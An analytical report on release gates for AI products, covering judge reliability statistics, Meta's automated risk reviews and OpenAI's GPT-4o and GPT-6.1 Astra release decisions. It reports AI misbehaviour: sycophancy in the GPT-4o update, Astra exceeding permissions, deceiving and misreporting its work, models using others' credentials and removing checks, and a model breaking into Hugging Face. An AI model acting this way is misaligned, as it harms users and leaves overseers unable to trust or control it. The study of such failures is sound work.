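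Maiorano also compared the gate with human judgement on 60 individual test cases, 20 that had failed and 40 that had passed. Two people and an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked each reply as acceptable or not without seeing the gate's verdict. The AI judge and the assistant's model came from the same family, so they may have shared some biases.

Raw agreement can be misleading in such a comparison. Two reviewers who each accept 90% of replies at random will agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

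κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The AI judge agreed with the gate on 38 of the 60 cases, or 63.3%. The gate had accepted 40 and the judge accepted 44, so the agreement expected by chance is (40/60 × 44/60) + (20/60 × 16/60) = 57.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.633 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578), or about 0.13.

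| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 83.3% | 0.36 |
| First person and gate | 66.7% | 0.17 |
| Second person and gate | 63.3% | 0.00 |
| AI judge and gate | 63.3% | 0.13 |
| AI judge and first person | 80.0% | 0.44 |
| AI judge and second person | 73.3% | 0.15 |

These figures imply that the second person accepted 90% of the replies the gate had passed and 90% of those it had failed. The main reason is that a person reading a reply cannot see the faults for which the gate failed it. Of the 20 failed cases, 16 were too slow and the other four had faults in the assistant's internal routing or in the extraction of the metrics.

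Maiorano reasonably concludes that the gate and the AI judge detect different faults. But the judge rejected nine of the 40 replies that the gate had passed, because they were cut off, invented product features, avoided the question or used the wrong language. If the judge was right, the gate missed problems that users would notice. The study cannot show how often this happens, since the two people often disagreed with each other as well. It also tested verdicts on single replies, not on whether a whole version was fit for release.

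### Weak judges and small tests

An AI judge can be unreliable without any visible sign. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions using a company's documents. If evidence is missing or the judge returns an invalid score, the gate does not count the case as a pass, and a person can review it.

GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano judged the same 1,200 answers from a public benchmark to detect those that the documents did not support. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.783 and GPT-4.1 nano had 0.603. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen supported answer higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4.1 nano was only slightly better than guessing, but it always returned its scores in the right format with plausible explanations. GPT-4o's AUROC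 ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on its easiest set in the benchmark.

Both judges are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may well do better. The reference labels also came from language models, which the benchmark's makers had calibrated against human annotations. Zeloni and colleagues write that their benchmark results "do not validate the full release gate", and they recommend testing a judge against human labels in each new domain before its scores influence a release.

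They tested the gate's statistical rule separately, on simulated data. The rule calculates the probability that a new version's true pass rate is more than 3 percentage points below the old version's. In its stricter setting, it sends the version to human review at a probability of 40% and blocks it at 80%. They compared it with a simple rule that promotes any version whose observed pass rate is no more than 3 points below the old one's. In the simulation, a "worse" version had a true pass rate 5 points below the old version's.

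| Test cases | Worse versions promoted, simple rule | Worse versions promoted, AGO | Unchanged versions held back, simple rule | Unchanged versions held back, AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% |

The AGO rule makes fewer false passes than the simple rule but holds back more unchanged versions. Even with 200 test cases, it promotes more than a fifth of the worse versions. The choice of review limit mattered as much as the statistical method. When Zeloni and colleagues used a limit of 50% instead of 40% on the same simulated evidence, the gate promoted between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worse versions, at some test sizes more than the simple rule did.

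A gate that only compares each version with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. If five successive versions each score 2 points lower than the one before, the total loss is 10 points, although no single drop exceeds the 3-point allowance. A fixed minimum score prevents this. Google likewise recommends absolute measures alongside the comparisons in a canary release.

### Chance at the threshold

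A test with a perfect judge is still subject to chance, because the questions are only a sample of what users might ask. Suppose a model would handle 95% of all relevant prompts safely and a gate tests it on 200 of them. The standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies from one sample to another, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points

If the threshold is also 95%, the model passes about half the time, because its score is roughly as likely to fall above the threshold as below it. The figure is 58% if a score of exactly 95% counts as a pass and 45% if it does not. A model that passes is probably near the threshold, but not necessarily above it.

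Repeating the test makes a pass much more likely. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each time, the probability of at least one pass in three independent tries is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. A developer can end up repeating the test without intending to cheat, for instance after blaming a failed run on a technical fault or making a trivial change to the model.

Retries are more dangerous when the model is below the standard. A model with a true pass rate of 93% has about a 17% chance of scoring 95% or better on 200 prompts, and about a 42% chance of doing so at least once in three tries. If the developer instead combines all three runs into one test of 600 prompts, the chance of a false pass falls to about 3%. The amount of testing is the same, and the chance falls only because the developer decided beforehand to count every result.

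Software that checks a canary release every few minutes has many chances to mistake a random difference for a fault and wrongly block the release. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains that repeated checks raise the rate of false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix uses sequential tests, which keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a preset limit even with repeated checks.

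For severe harms, a developer may want to see no failures, but even a perfect score leaves some doubt. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a rate of 1%, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. These calculations also assume that the test prompts resemble real use, whereas an attacker will look for prompts that make the model fail.

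### When harm is irreversible

Automatic gates work well for ordinary software because companies release often, see faults quickly and can undo most of the damage. Netflix uses real traffic to test changes to the data that describes its films and series, and Amados (2026), in *The Data Canary*, reports that the system detects problems in under 10 minutes. If a bad change gets through, engineers can restore the old version and adjust the gate before the next release. An occasional false pass is tolerable under these conditions, and an error budget limits how many failures a service can have.

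Google treats some harms differently even in ordinary software. Its calculation of the harm from canary releases covers only the service's availability and explicitly leaves out incidents such as data leaks. In Google's example of a contacts app, engineers should promptly fix a fault that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google says it may be right to shut down the whole service while engineers investigate, however much of the error budget remains.

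These methods are even less suited to dangerous capabilities. A 5% canary reduces the damage from a web fault by 95% because each failed request does a small and similar amount of harm. If a model can help someone build a weapon, one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one person in 100,000 intends serious misuse, a canary that reaches 500,000 people will include about five such people. The usual measures would not reveal the problem, since they count a fast and complete answer to an attacker as a success. The attack might come months later, and withdrawing the model would not remove what the attacker had learned.

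A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use and withdraw it, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The developer can do neither once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep a copy, run the model unmonitored and try to train away its safeguards. There is no canary stage, because even the first download is a full release to that person. A gate for published weights therefore has to catch problems before release, using only tests whose results are subject to sampling error.

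An automatic rule can still be useful here if it can only hold a model back. A test that finds a dangerous capability could block the release without anyone's approval, while a clean result would only allow people to consider releasing the model. The developer then loses time and revenue if the test wrongly blocks a model, but no model is released solely because the test missed a dangerous capability.

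Many changes to AI products fall between these extremes. A company can withdraw a new recommendation feature within minutes, but it may take months to learn that the feature exposed teenagers to harmful material, which error rates don't measure.

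## Meta's automated review of product risks

Meta constantly makes in-between changes of this kind to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and for years its staff reviewed them for possible harm before launch. On 31 May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these risk assessments.

### From human reviewers to a questionnaire

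Under the earlier system, people carried out almost all of what Meta called privacy and integrity reviews. They considered whether a change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading or toxic content, and they had to approve it before it could go out to billions of users. According to current and former employees, a 2012 agreement between Meta and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, required the privacy reviews.

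In the new process, the engineers and managers building a feature fill in a questionnaire about it. In most cases they receive an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the same team verifies that it has met the requirements. A project can still go to a human reviewer if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but NPR reports that human review is no longer the default and that the team decides whether to ask for it. One employee said Meta had been expanding the process through April and May.

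The documents showed that Meta was considering automation for some sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which covers violent content and falsehoods. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. Although both lists include AI, the reported process applies to products and features, and is not evidence that Meta used a questionnaire to decide whether to release a new language model.

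Users in the European Union may notice less of a change. An internal announcement said that decisions about products and user data there would remain with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

### Meta's account

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. It told Fortune that the benefit of the technology was "consistency and predictability" (Burleigh, 2025, *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*). The company neither confirmed nor denied the details of NPR's report.

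Sherman gave a fuller answer at an online event held by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He explained that staff had looked at the decisions they were already making and worked out which parts they could write as rules in advance. Software would then apply the rules so that nobody had to remember them. In his example, people write rules for deleting data, software checks a new product against them, and a person does a final review. Anything the software flags or the rules do not cover also goes to a person.

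Applying a fixed rule automatically is a form of pre-commitment. If a rule requires every product to delete location data after 90 days, for example, a manager with a deadline has no reviewer to persuade.

Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so his account is closer to NPR's than the dispute suggests. They differ mainly on the next step. Sherman's example ends with a human review, but in the slide NPR saw, most teams confirm their own compliance. If the slide is accurate, Sherman could still truthfully say that AI makes no risk decisions, because people set the rules, even though nobody outside the team makes a decision about the particular product.

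At a company that makes many small changes, 90% of reviews could also plausibly be low-risk. But NPR reported that the automated share would include critical updates to Meta's algorithms and changes to how people can share content. The 90% figure is therefore hard to judge without knowing what Meta counts as low-risk.

### A larger role for AI

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, credited automation with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". The published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, which fits Sherman's description of software that applies written rules.

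Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, a public post of 31 March, that Meta is turning its privacy review into a broader, company-wide "Risk Review" with AI at its core. The AI fills in parts of the forms, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. It also suggests fixes and helps monitor products after launch. Meta intends manual work to be the fallback.

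Sherman's software applied rules that people had written. Protti describes AI that also looks for risks and recommends remedies, which takes some judgement. Protti says the AI strengthens human judgement rather than replacing it. In most cases it does a "first pass" and experts check its work for accuracy, which leaves them more time for novel and high-impact cases.

The post does not specify whether experts check every first pass or only some, or how thoroughly. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. If there were 30,000, spending 20 minutes on each would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time employees, while spending a full day on each would take more than 130 employees. Both could count as double-checking, but experts would be much more prone to automation bias in a 20-minute check.

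### The critics and Meta's answers

A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, meant "you're creating higher risks". Meta replied that the faster route was only for low-risk decisions. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, partly supported the change. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need to use more AI, with people checking it. Another former employee called the emphasis on speed almost "self-defeating", because outsiders who scrutinise Meta's launches regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously. That criticism also applies to the human reviews, which those launches had gone through.

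Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was worried about product managers and engineers assessing the risks. Most of them are not privacy experts, he said, and Meta evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He saw room for automation but expected quality to suffer if Meta took it too far. Sherman's account addresses the concern about expertise, because a team can follow a rule about data deletion without being expert enough to write it. It does less to address the incentive to launch quickly, since the team still supplies the facts to which the software applies the rule.

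EPIC, an American privacy advocacy group, doubts that AI can review product risks at all. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that an AI model repeats the patterns in its training data, so one trained on Meta's past approvals would approve similar products and miss new kinds of risk. Meta does not appear to have answered EPIC directly, but Sherman had already said that people wrote the rules and handled whatever the rules left out, which would avoid much of the problem. That defence is weaker for the 2026 system, in which AI looks for risks itself, and Protti does not explain whether Meta trained it on past reviews. Still, EPIC's claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong, because a language model that reads a product proposal can suggest a misuse that no checklist includes. Only testing would show how reliably it does so.

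EPIC's own evidence also suggests that restoring human review would not be enough. An internal Meta policy allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Software enforcing that policy would have passed the chatbots every time, but the mistake was in a standard that people had set. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji accept that leadership makes the high-level decisions, and they want regulators to require outside scrutiny and make companies publish their risk assessments.

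### Self-reported answers and the "low-risk" label

According to Protti, experts used to spend hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. That work probably gave someone outside the product team a chance to notice what the team had left out. With a questionnaire, the team that wants to launch the product also describes it.

Product teams can bias the result without lying. Suppose a form asks whether a feature "significantly" changes the use of personal data. An engineer can honestly think the change is minor, and other teams that want to launch will tend to settle their doubts the same way. The software then applies its rules consistently to answers that lean towards release. AI could correct some of this bias if it filled in the form from the product's code, but if it worked from the team's own description, it would repeat any omissions.

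The answers also help to determine which cases a person sees. Let s be the share of seriously risky features that the sorting sends to human reviewers, h the share of those that the reviewers catch, and a the share of the remaining risky features that the automated check catches. Then

share of risky features caught = s × h + (1 − s) × a

In a hypothetical year, 200 proposed features are seriously risky. The sorting step sends 70% of them to human reviewers, who catch 90% of what they see. It labels the rest "low-risk" and leaves them to an automated check, which catches 10%. The process therefore catches 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the risky features, or 132. Of the 68 it misses, 54 never reached a reviewer. Perfect reviewers would raise the number caught only to 146, while sending 95% of the risky features to the original reviewers would raise it to 172.

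Automation could still be an improvement. If the old reviewers saw every proposal but were so rushed that they caught only 60% of the risky ones, they would have found 120, fewer than the new process. If they caught 70%, they would have found 140, and the new process would be worse. Nobody outside Meta can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

Some evidence from Britain suggests that companies rate their own risks too low. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risks they pose to users, and the regulator, Ofcom, examined 104 records of these assessments in 2025. *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), a briefing from the online safety charity Molly Rose Foundation, reports that one major platform, which it does not name, claimed to be low-risk for every harm the platform analysed. These are legally required assessments of whole services rather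 than Meta's internal product reviews, but the incentive to rate risks low is similar. Ofcom now expects companies to explain "low" and "negligible" ratings and give evidence for them, according to *What can we learn* by the law firm Wiggin.

### A hypothetical feature

In an invented example, the team behind a photo-sharing app plans to suggest new contacts to people who often visit the same places. The questionnaire asks whether the feature collects new data, shares data outside the company, targets under-18s or makes private posts public. The team truthfully answers no to all four questions, because users have already allowed the app to record their location. The instant decision rates the feature low-risk and requires an off switch and a 90-day limit on stored locations. The team builds both, confirms this, and launches the feature.

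One user has left a violent partner and opened a new account under another name. They both still collect their child from the same school, so the app suggests her new account to him. The form had no question about what one user could learn about another who is hiding from them.

Sherman's safeguard sends issues that the rules don't cover to a person, but it works only if the software can recognise those issues. Here the form is complete and none of the answers is alarming. An audit that checked only whether the software had applied the rules correctly would also pass the feature, so an auditor would have to examine the feature itself. Usage figures might look excellent, because most users like the suggestions.

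A human reviewer with 40 proposals to read that week could easily miss the danger, while one who had worked with victims of abuse might think of it at once. A language model scanning the full proposal might also raise it, which would make the 2026 system better than a questionnaire alone. Once anyone has found the gap, Meta can add a question to the form for every later team, whereas one reviewer's experience may never reach other reviewers.

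### Missing figures and outside checks

Meta has not published the figures that would support its claim of greater accuracy. These include how often the system labels a risky product low-risk, what the company's audits have found, and how often experts override the AI. An override rate would be hard to interpret alone, because a low rate, such as 1%, could mean that the system is excellent or that it is poor and the experts barely check it.

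A clean audit would also mean little unless Meta disclosed how many decisions it had checked and how it chose them. Suppose Meta automates 27,000 decisions a year and re-examines a random 1% of them, or 270. If 0.5% of the automated decisions (135) miss a serious risk, there is a 26% chance (0.995²⁷⁰) that the sample contains none of them.

Outside bodies have some power to ask for this information. Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC requires independent privacy audits every two years until 2039, according to Radical Compliance. But as of late 2026, no regulator or independent assessor appears to have published a finding on the automated review.

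In Britain, a week after NPR's report, 24 organisations and individuals, including the former Meta safety lead Arturo Bejar, wrote to ask the regulator, Ofcom, to declare that a wholly or mainly automated assessment would not normally meet the legal standard of "suitable and sufficient" (Molly Rose Foundation, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act*, 2025). Meta again denied using AI to make decisions about risk (Figueiredo, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*, 2025). Ofcom officials did not go as far as the letter asked, saying that platforms could use AI in these assessments as long as humans remained accountable (Figueiredo, *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge*, 2025). The staff who complete, review and approve an assessment must sign it, but a signature does not prove that anyone checked the AI's work closely.

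Ofcom confirmed in February 2026 that it had not penalised Meta for failing to complete a children's risk assessment. This is little evidence of the quality of Meta's assessments, because companies have to submit them only when Ofcom asks.

The European Commission has been more critical. By late April 2026 it had preliminarily found that Meta's risk assessment for Instagram and Facebook did not adequately identify the dangers to children under 13. It also said that Meta appeared to have disregarded scientific evidence about their vulnerability, The Paypers reported. The EU's Digital Services Act requires this assessment. The Commission opened the case in May 2024, about a year before the reported change to product reviews.

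## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Much more is public about individual release decisions at OpenAI than at Meta. OpenAI has explained two that had opposite outcomes. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, despite some expert testers' doubts, and withdrew it days later. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set.

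### The checks on the GPT-4o update

The fault in the GPT-4o update was sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. It ran several kinds of check before each launch, but only some could stop a release.

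| Check | What it examined | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | OpenAI treated them as a guide to usefulness |
| Spot checks ("vibe checks") | How the model seemed to experts who spent time talking to it | Not formally |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes |
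| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe harms such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, for the most advanced models or risky new products | Yes, where they applied |
| Tests of hallucination (made-up facts) and deception | How often the model misled people | Rarely, as OpenAI mostly used them to track progress |
| A/B tests | Whether a small group of users preferred the new version to the old one | Not formally, but they weighed heavily in the decision |

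None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but they had not yet turned this work into a required pre-launch test.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective remarks. It launched the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

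The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after two days of watching how people used the model, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

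The A/B test worked much like a canary release, and the update passed it. Full release then revealed the fault within three days. The way OpenAI had trained the update makes it doubtful that a larger A/B test would have been enough to catch the fault.

### User approval as goal and as evidence

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI had also seen cases in which the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

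User approval was therefore part of what the model learned to produce. It was also part of the evidence for launching, because the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and asked users which of two answers they preferred. A very simplified formula shows the difficulty:

approval = helpfulness + pleasure at hearing agreement

Suppose the old version scores 6 for helpfulness and 1 for agreement, for a total approval score of 7, and the new version scores 5 and 3, for a total of 8. Training that rewards approval will push the model towards the new version, and an A/B test that measures approval will then show that users prefer it. Neither will detect that the model has become less helpful. Adding more users to the test reduces the noise in the approval estimate but not the bias.

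A good A/B result would have been stronger evidence if the model had not been trained on the same kind of feedback. Thumbs-down ratings are still useful, since they usually mean that something went wrong. But a developer that trains a model to score well on a measure needs another way to check the result. To check for sycophancy, a tester could show the model a weak business plan, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. A sycophantic model would rate the plan higher when it was presented as the user's, whether or not users liked its answers.

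The offline evaluations failed to catch the behaviour because OpenAI had not made them broad or deep enough.

A fully automatic gate built from these checks would also have released the update. OpenAI's staff could have stopped it, but they relied on the quantitative results over the testers' remarks. This resembles automation bias, although they did consider the remarks before rejecting them. A gate with a sycophancy test might have blocked the update, and so might a committee that gave more weight to its testers' remarks.

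### What a tester's doubt is worth

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on rough measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give spot checks more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

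The promise restores some of the human discretion that automated tests remove. Whether that reduces error depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be sound. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 6 of those 10. If they also feel uneasy about 18 of the 90 sound updates, 6 of their 24 doubts are justified, so a doubt raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 25%. If they feel uneasy about 54 of the 90 sound updates, only 6 of their 60 doubts are justified, so a doubt leaves the chance of a serious fault at 10%.

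There is no public record of how often OpenAI's testers had similar doubts before launches that went well. People forget vague warnings unless a failure follows, so the remarks about GPT-4o may look more perceptive now than they did in April 2025. The bail judges described earlier are a reason for caution, since most of them made things worse when they trusted their sense that a case was exceptional.

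Blocking every update that made testers uneasy would also be wasteful. In the first version of the example, OpenAI would hold back 18 sound updates to stop 6 faulty ones. A less wasteful response would be to delay the launch for a few days while someone works out what the testers have noticed and writes a test for it. In this case, sycophancy was already a good candidate, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing it in the same model.

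Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise. Anyone can compare a published score with a published threshold, but there is no record of a qualitative signal unless the company writes it down before the launch.

### What the Preparedness Framework left out

OpenAI had published the version of its Preparedness Framework described at the start on 15 April 2025, nine days before the rollout began. Its assessments begin with automated tests, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents as a way to keep up with more frequent model improvements. Expert-led "deep dives" are meant to ensure that the tests measure the right things. The framework came out shortly after reports that the company had shortened its safety reviews considerably. Johannes Heidecke, an OpenAI safety executive, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according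 to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automated tests save time, but this improves the safety judgement only if the company uses that time for deeper expert studies rather than to launch sooner.

The framework would probably not have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI tracks a danger under it only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible on that scale without advanced AI) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that encourages bad personal decisions could hurt many people without causing the mass casualties or vast financial losses that the framework counts as severe. OpenAI had also just removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria. The framework normally covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI therefore applied its most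 formal checks to the risk of rare catastrophes and reviewed the chatbot's personality through a looser process, even though people were already asking it for intimate advice.

For the risks it covers, the framework requires more caution about good results than the A/B test did. OpenAI treats any measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. A low score is therefore not conclusive, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence even when every automated test result is below its threshold.

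The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release is another attempt at pre-commitment. Besides meeting the conditions described earlier, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's model lacks comparable protection and share information showing that its own safeguards remain stronger. Setting these conditions in advance is better than improvising them after a rival's launch. But the company that wants the exception also judges whether the conditions hold, and the framework doesn't require an outside body to agree.

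### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. The company had recently found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI said the new measures were part of a wider tightening and not only a response to the break-in, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

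In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update it again before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, the company put Astra at that level in *Path to Astra*, though it had not yet published an update. The system card for the released model, GPT-6 Astra, followed two days later.

This exposed a gap in the pre-commitment, because the 2025 framework defined the Critical level for cybersecurity but did not specify which safeguards a model at that level would need. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them. In August OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its stronger security standard, and in September it published a post that placed Astra at the Critical level and described the safeguards it considered sufficient. The threshold was in place more than a year before anyone had a model to apply it to,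 but OpenAI did not publicly describe the safeguards until a model was nearly ready for release, when the temptation to settle for the safeguards already available is strongest.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by late November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses models against the High and Critical levels.

Structured safety documentation may replace or supplement them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce it before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, it would take the form of a "safety case", a comprehensive argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is working on a framework to turn the practice into rules. A safety case would place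 the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas a threshold lets them continue until a test finds something. It would also give judgement a larger role, because people would have to write the argument and convince others of it.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which carried out this work, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

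### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026 as planned. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

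The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that in tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe (cited in Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

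Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", where the model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. An assistant asked to update a sales report might lack permission to open one of the files. A lazy model would stop there, perhaps without trying an obvious alternative that it is allowed to use, while an overeager one would open the file with a colleague's password. Overeagerness is a realistic worry because OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company's audits have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that stood in their way.

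A gate that averaged task completion and staying within permissions could have let such a model through. In an invented example, the old model finishes 80% of its tasks and stays within its permissions in 98%, for an average of 89%. The new model finishes 90% and stays within its permissions in 95%, for an average of 92.5%. The average rises even though the new model oversteps its permissions in 5% of tasks instead of 2%. A separate minimum of 97% for staying within permissions would block it.

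Somebody still has to choose that minimum. Over 10,000 tasks, the new model in the example finishes 1,000 more and oversteps 300 more times. Releasing it makes sense only if one overstep is less bad than about three unfinished tasks. That might be true if the overstep means reading a file without asking, but probably not if it means deleting a customer's records. Testers can count the oversteps, but deciding how bad they are takes a value judgement, much like the one about loss and benefit discussed at the start.

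User approval would also have been a poor guide to whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Users like an assistant that finishes the job, and someone who reads a confident report that the work is done may not discover for weeks that the report left out a problem. An A/B test could easily have favoured the model for the same behaviour that led OpenAI to withhold it.

### Reviews by stage and the release of GPT-6.2

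In its 18 November 2026 post on its safety reviews at each stage, OpenAI names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. OpenAI tests whether a model behaves as intended before employees use it. Before public release, the company also has to consider deliberate misuse and faults that would matter only on a very large scale. Employees may still have access to a model that is withheld from the public.

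Several reviews are safer than one only if they can catch different mistakes. If two reviews each have a 30% chance of missing a certain fault, and those chances are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If the second review relies on the same tests as the first, the figure stays close to 30%. Employees' use of the model between reviews can supply new evidence, though OpenAI cautions that its researchers' work may not resemble what other people do with a model. Internal use also adds pressure to release, because by the last review the model has probably become part of many people's daily work and of the company's launch plans.

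OpenAI said in September that it would investigate what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and keep refining the underlying model. It does not appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra since. On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, it launched two successors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes them as a frontier model for the hardest projects and a more efficient one for everyday work.

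The successors have a related weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting of its own work was one of the two stated reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but getting worse at this is evidently not enough on its own to block a release.

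That may be reasonable. GPT-6.2 Astra might fail to mention obstacles slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6.1 Astra did so far more often and also exceeded its permissions. But OpenAI might also have lowered its standard for release in those seven weeks, under pressure to release something after a cancelled launch. Scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, and the GPT-6.2 card has a page on "blocker deception". GPT-6.1 Astra never got a system card, because one normally accompanies a release, yet its results would reveal the most about OpenAI's standard.

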